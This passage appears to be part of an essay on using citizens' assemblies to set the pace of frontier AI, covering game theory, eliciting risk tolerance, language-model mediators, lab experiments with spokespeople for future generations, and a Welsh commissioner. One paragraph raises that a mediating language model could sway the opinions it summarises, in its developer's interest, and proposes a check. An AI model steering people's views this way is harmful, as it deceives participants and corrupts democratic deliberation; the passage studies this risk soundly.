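Some people now want citizens' assemblies to have a larger role. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* proposes a permanent one for Britain. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, suggest a global assembly, independent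 of governments and AI companies, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

Landemore and Tang compare the race between countries to a stag hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but each will cooperate only if they trust the others to do the same. Suppose a country gains 4 if it and its rival both slow down, 3 if it races, and nothing if it slows down alone. It should slow down only if it thinks its rival is at least 75 percent likely to do so too. An assembly that both sides trusted, together with inspections, might raise that probability. But if racing while the rival slowed down were worth 5, each country would race even if it trusted the other completely, and an assembly could help only if it had a way to change the gains. Governments that expect a decisive military advantage from AI may see the race this second way.

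### What would make a deliberation yield a number

An assembly that asks for "strong safeguards" has not said how much growth it would give up to get them. Members with γ = 1 and γ = 3 could both vote for that request. To measure γ, organisers would have to include numbers in the choices, for example by asking whether humanity should accept a 7 percent danger in return for doubling everyone's income. In Jones's calibration, someone with γ = 2 would agree and someone with γ = 3 would refuse.

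Organisers could use the scenarios from the choice experiment described earlier, in which a computer varies the danger, the income gain and who receives it. Each member would answer privately before the discussion, hear reasons from people who had chosen differently, and answer privately again. The answers would be private because a group that must agree on one figure may settle on a round number or give in to its most confident member. The organisers would publish the whole range of answers and the reasons of people who rejected every scenario.

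The members could set a limit on acceptable danger, such as 10 percent, and leave technical experts to judge whether a particular AI was below it. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, points out that believing in deliberative democracy does not settle which questions about AI suit an assembly. This question seems a good candidate, because citizens have as much right as experts to set the limit. But the experts who estimated the danger would still have great influence, since under a 10 percent limit, changing an estimate from 9 to 11 percent would stop a launch.

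A single assembly would also give an imprecise number. Suppose 40 members set an average limit of 13 percent, which corresponds to γ = 2, and their answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If they answered independently, the margin of error would be about 3 points. But people's answers become more alike when they talk to each other. If the members sat at five tables of eight, and differences between tables accounted for a fifth of the variation in their answers, the margin would be about 5 points. The true limit could then be anywhere from 8 to 18 percent, and γ anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.

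That calculation leaves out the effect of the briefing, because all 40 members would hear the same experts. Organisers could measure this effect by running several assemblies at once with different speakers. If the average limit was 8 percent in one assembly and 20 percent in another, a government would learn that the limit depended mainly on which speakers the members had heard.

### Language models as mediators and stand-ins

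Assemblies are expensive, partly because groups need skilled people to guide them. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground*, tested a language model in that role. The model drafted a group statement from each participant's opinion, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants endorsed the model's statements more strongly than a human mediator's, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Simply showing people each other's opinions did not reduce the division.

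Mediation is promising for finding proposals that many people can accept, but it could hide the disagreement that a researcher wants to measure. Nearly everyone can endorse the statement that AI should advance only as fast as is safe. If the statement instead capped the danger at 10 percent, someone with γ = 3 would have a reason to object, because they would accept a danger of at most about 8 percent in exchange for a tenfold rise in consumption. A mediator that looks for agreement tends to favour the vaguer wording, so researchers who want a number should require one in every draft.

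A language model can also influence the opinions it is meant to summarise, which is a particular concern when the subject is AI and the model's developer has an interest in the answer. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model's effect with that of a deliberative poll on the same questions. If people who talked to the model changed their opinions in the same direction as people who read a balanced briefing and questioned experts, it would be less likely that the model had biased them.

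The Swiss members deliberated without AI and rated their human facilitators 10.1 out of 11 for creating a constructive climate. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes online discussions of social care among 41 residents of the London borough of Camden. Several would have preferred to see each other during the audio-only parts. This evidence is limited, but it suggests that participants value contact with other people as well as a well-worded statement.

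Some researchers would use models to predict what citizens would say. The Collective Intelligence Project has used answers from its Global Dialogues to build a test of how faithfully models represent the views of different social groups. Such a test has to examine the spread of opinions as well as the average. Suppose three groups of equal size would accept risks of up to 28, 13 and 8 percent. The average is about 16 percent, and a model that gave this answer for everyone would get the average right. But at a risk of 15 percent, it would predict a unanimous vote to go ahead, when two thirds of people would vote against.

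Researchers can correct such errors when they have real answers to compare against. They have no answers from people born in 2100, so a model used to represent those people would be extrapolating from the opinions of people who are alive now or have lived in the past.

### Experiments with a voice for the future

Laboratory researchers get around this problem by having one group of participants play the future generation of another. In an experiment by Hauser and colleagues (2014), voting protected a resource that groups passed on to their successors. Voting can do this even if some people are selfish. Suppose five people share a stock of fish that will recover if they take no more than 50 in total. Three want to take 10 each and the other two want 20 each. If everyone decides alone, they take 70 and the next group gets nothing. If they vote and everyone must take the median amount, which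 is 10, they take 50 and the stock recovers.

The vote works here because most of the group already cares about its successors, and it binds the minority that does not. If three of the five wanted to take 20, the median would be 20 and the vote would destroy the stock. Voting also fails if the two selfish people can stay outside it, because they will take 40 between them whatever the others decide. An agreement on AI has the same weakness if it leaves out a country or company that can build a dangerous system alone. In the example, everyone also knows how much the stock can bear, but experts disagree about how much danger faster AI development would create.

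In such a game, no one speaks for future people when voters make decisions that affect them. Kamijo and colleagues (2017) instead assigned one negotiator to represent future people. That negotiator might think harder about what later people need, and so learn something about their interests. Or she might become more generous, or feel obliged to play her part well. Any of these would explain equally well why a group left more for its successors.

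A different experiment could separate generosity from insight into what successors want, because successors in a laboratory are real people who can be asked. Suppose the next group can receive either 10 dollars each for certain or a coin toss between nothing and 24 dollars. Both options cost the present group the same, so generosity is no reason to prefer either. Researchers would ask the spokesperson which option most successors will choose, and ask someone without the role the same question. If spokespeople leave more money than others but predict no better, the role has made them more generous without improving their understanding of what successors want.

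Researchers could run a slower version of the test for real future generations. They might ask 20-year-olds how much risk they expect to accept at 30, then interview them again ten years later. If people cannot predict their own attitudes ten years ahead, there is little reason to trust their predictions about people in 2100.

If voters neglect later generations, a spokesperson who makes them more generous may still be useful, even if she knows nothing special about the future, because she corrects part of that error. But her effect should then count as a change in the weight that present people give to later well-being, which economists express through ρ, and not as evidence that people in 2100 will have a γ of 2 instead of 1.

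A spokesperson for the future would also have to decide what to argue for. One might say that people in 2100 would want a ten-year pause in AI development, and another that they would want a fast launch. Appointing a spokesperson does not settle which view is right, so an assembly may need several who disagree.

### Permanent spokespeople

Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, whose job is to speak for people who will live later. Unlike a spokesperson in a two-hour experiment, such an office can keep working between elections and build up expertise. But its effect is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same country without a commissioner.

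Counting a commissioner's reports or meetings would measure activity, but not whether decisions had changed. Better evidence would be a project that ministers had formally approved and then altered, citing the commissioner's objection. Researchers could also compare trends in similar places. If Welsh councils cut spending on new roads by 20 percent after the office opened and councils in neighbouring parts of England cut theirs by 15 percent, the office could account for only about 5 percentage points of the cut. Even that difference might have another cause, since a country whose voters already care about the future is more likely to create such an office.

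For AI, a commissioner's powers would matter as much as her judgement. A right to comment would do little if a company could release a system before she had time to assess it. A stronger power would be a right to delay an irreversible step until an assembly or a court had reviewed it, like that of the independent body Thompson proposes. However, such delays would harm people too old or ill to wait.

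If future people had votes instead of a commissioner, the number of votes could decide the outcome. Suppose an assembly has 90 members, of whom 30 would accept a danger of up to 28 percent, 30 up to 13 percent and 30 up to 8 percent. At a danger of 12 percent, 60 would vote to launch an AI and 30 would vote against. Suppose the assembly then adds seats for future people, whose representatives assume γ = 2 and Buchak's extra caution, and so accept at most 5 percent. With 29 of these seats, the launch would pass by one vote, and with 31 it would fail by one. No experiment can show how many seats are right, because that depends on how much weight the living think future people deserve.
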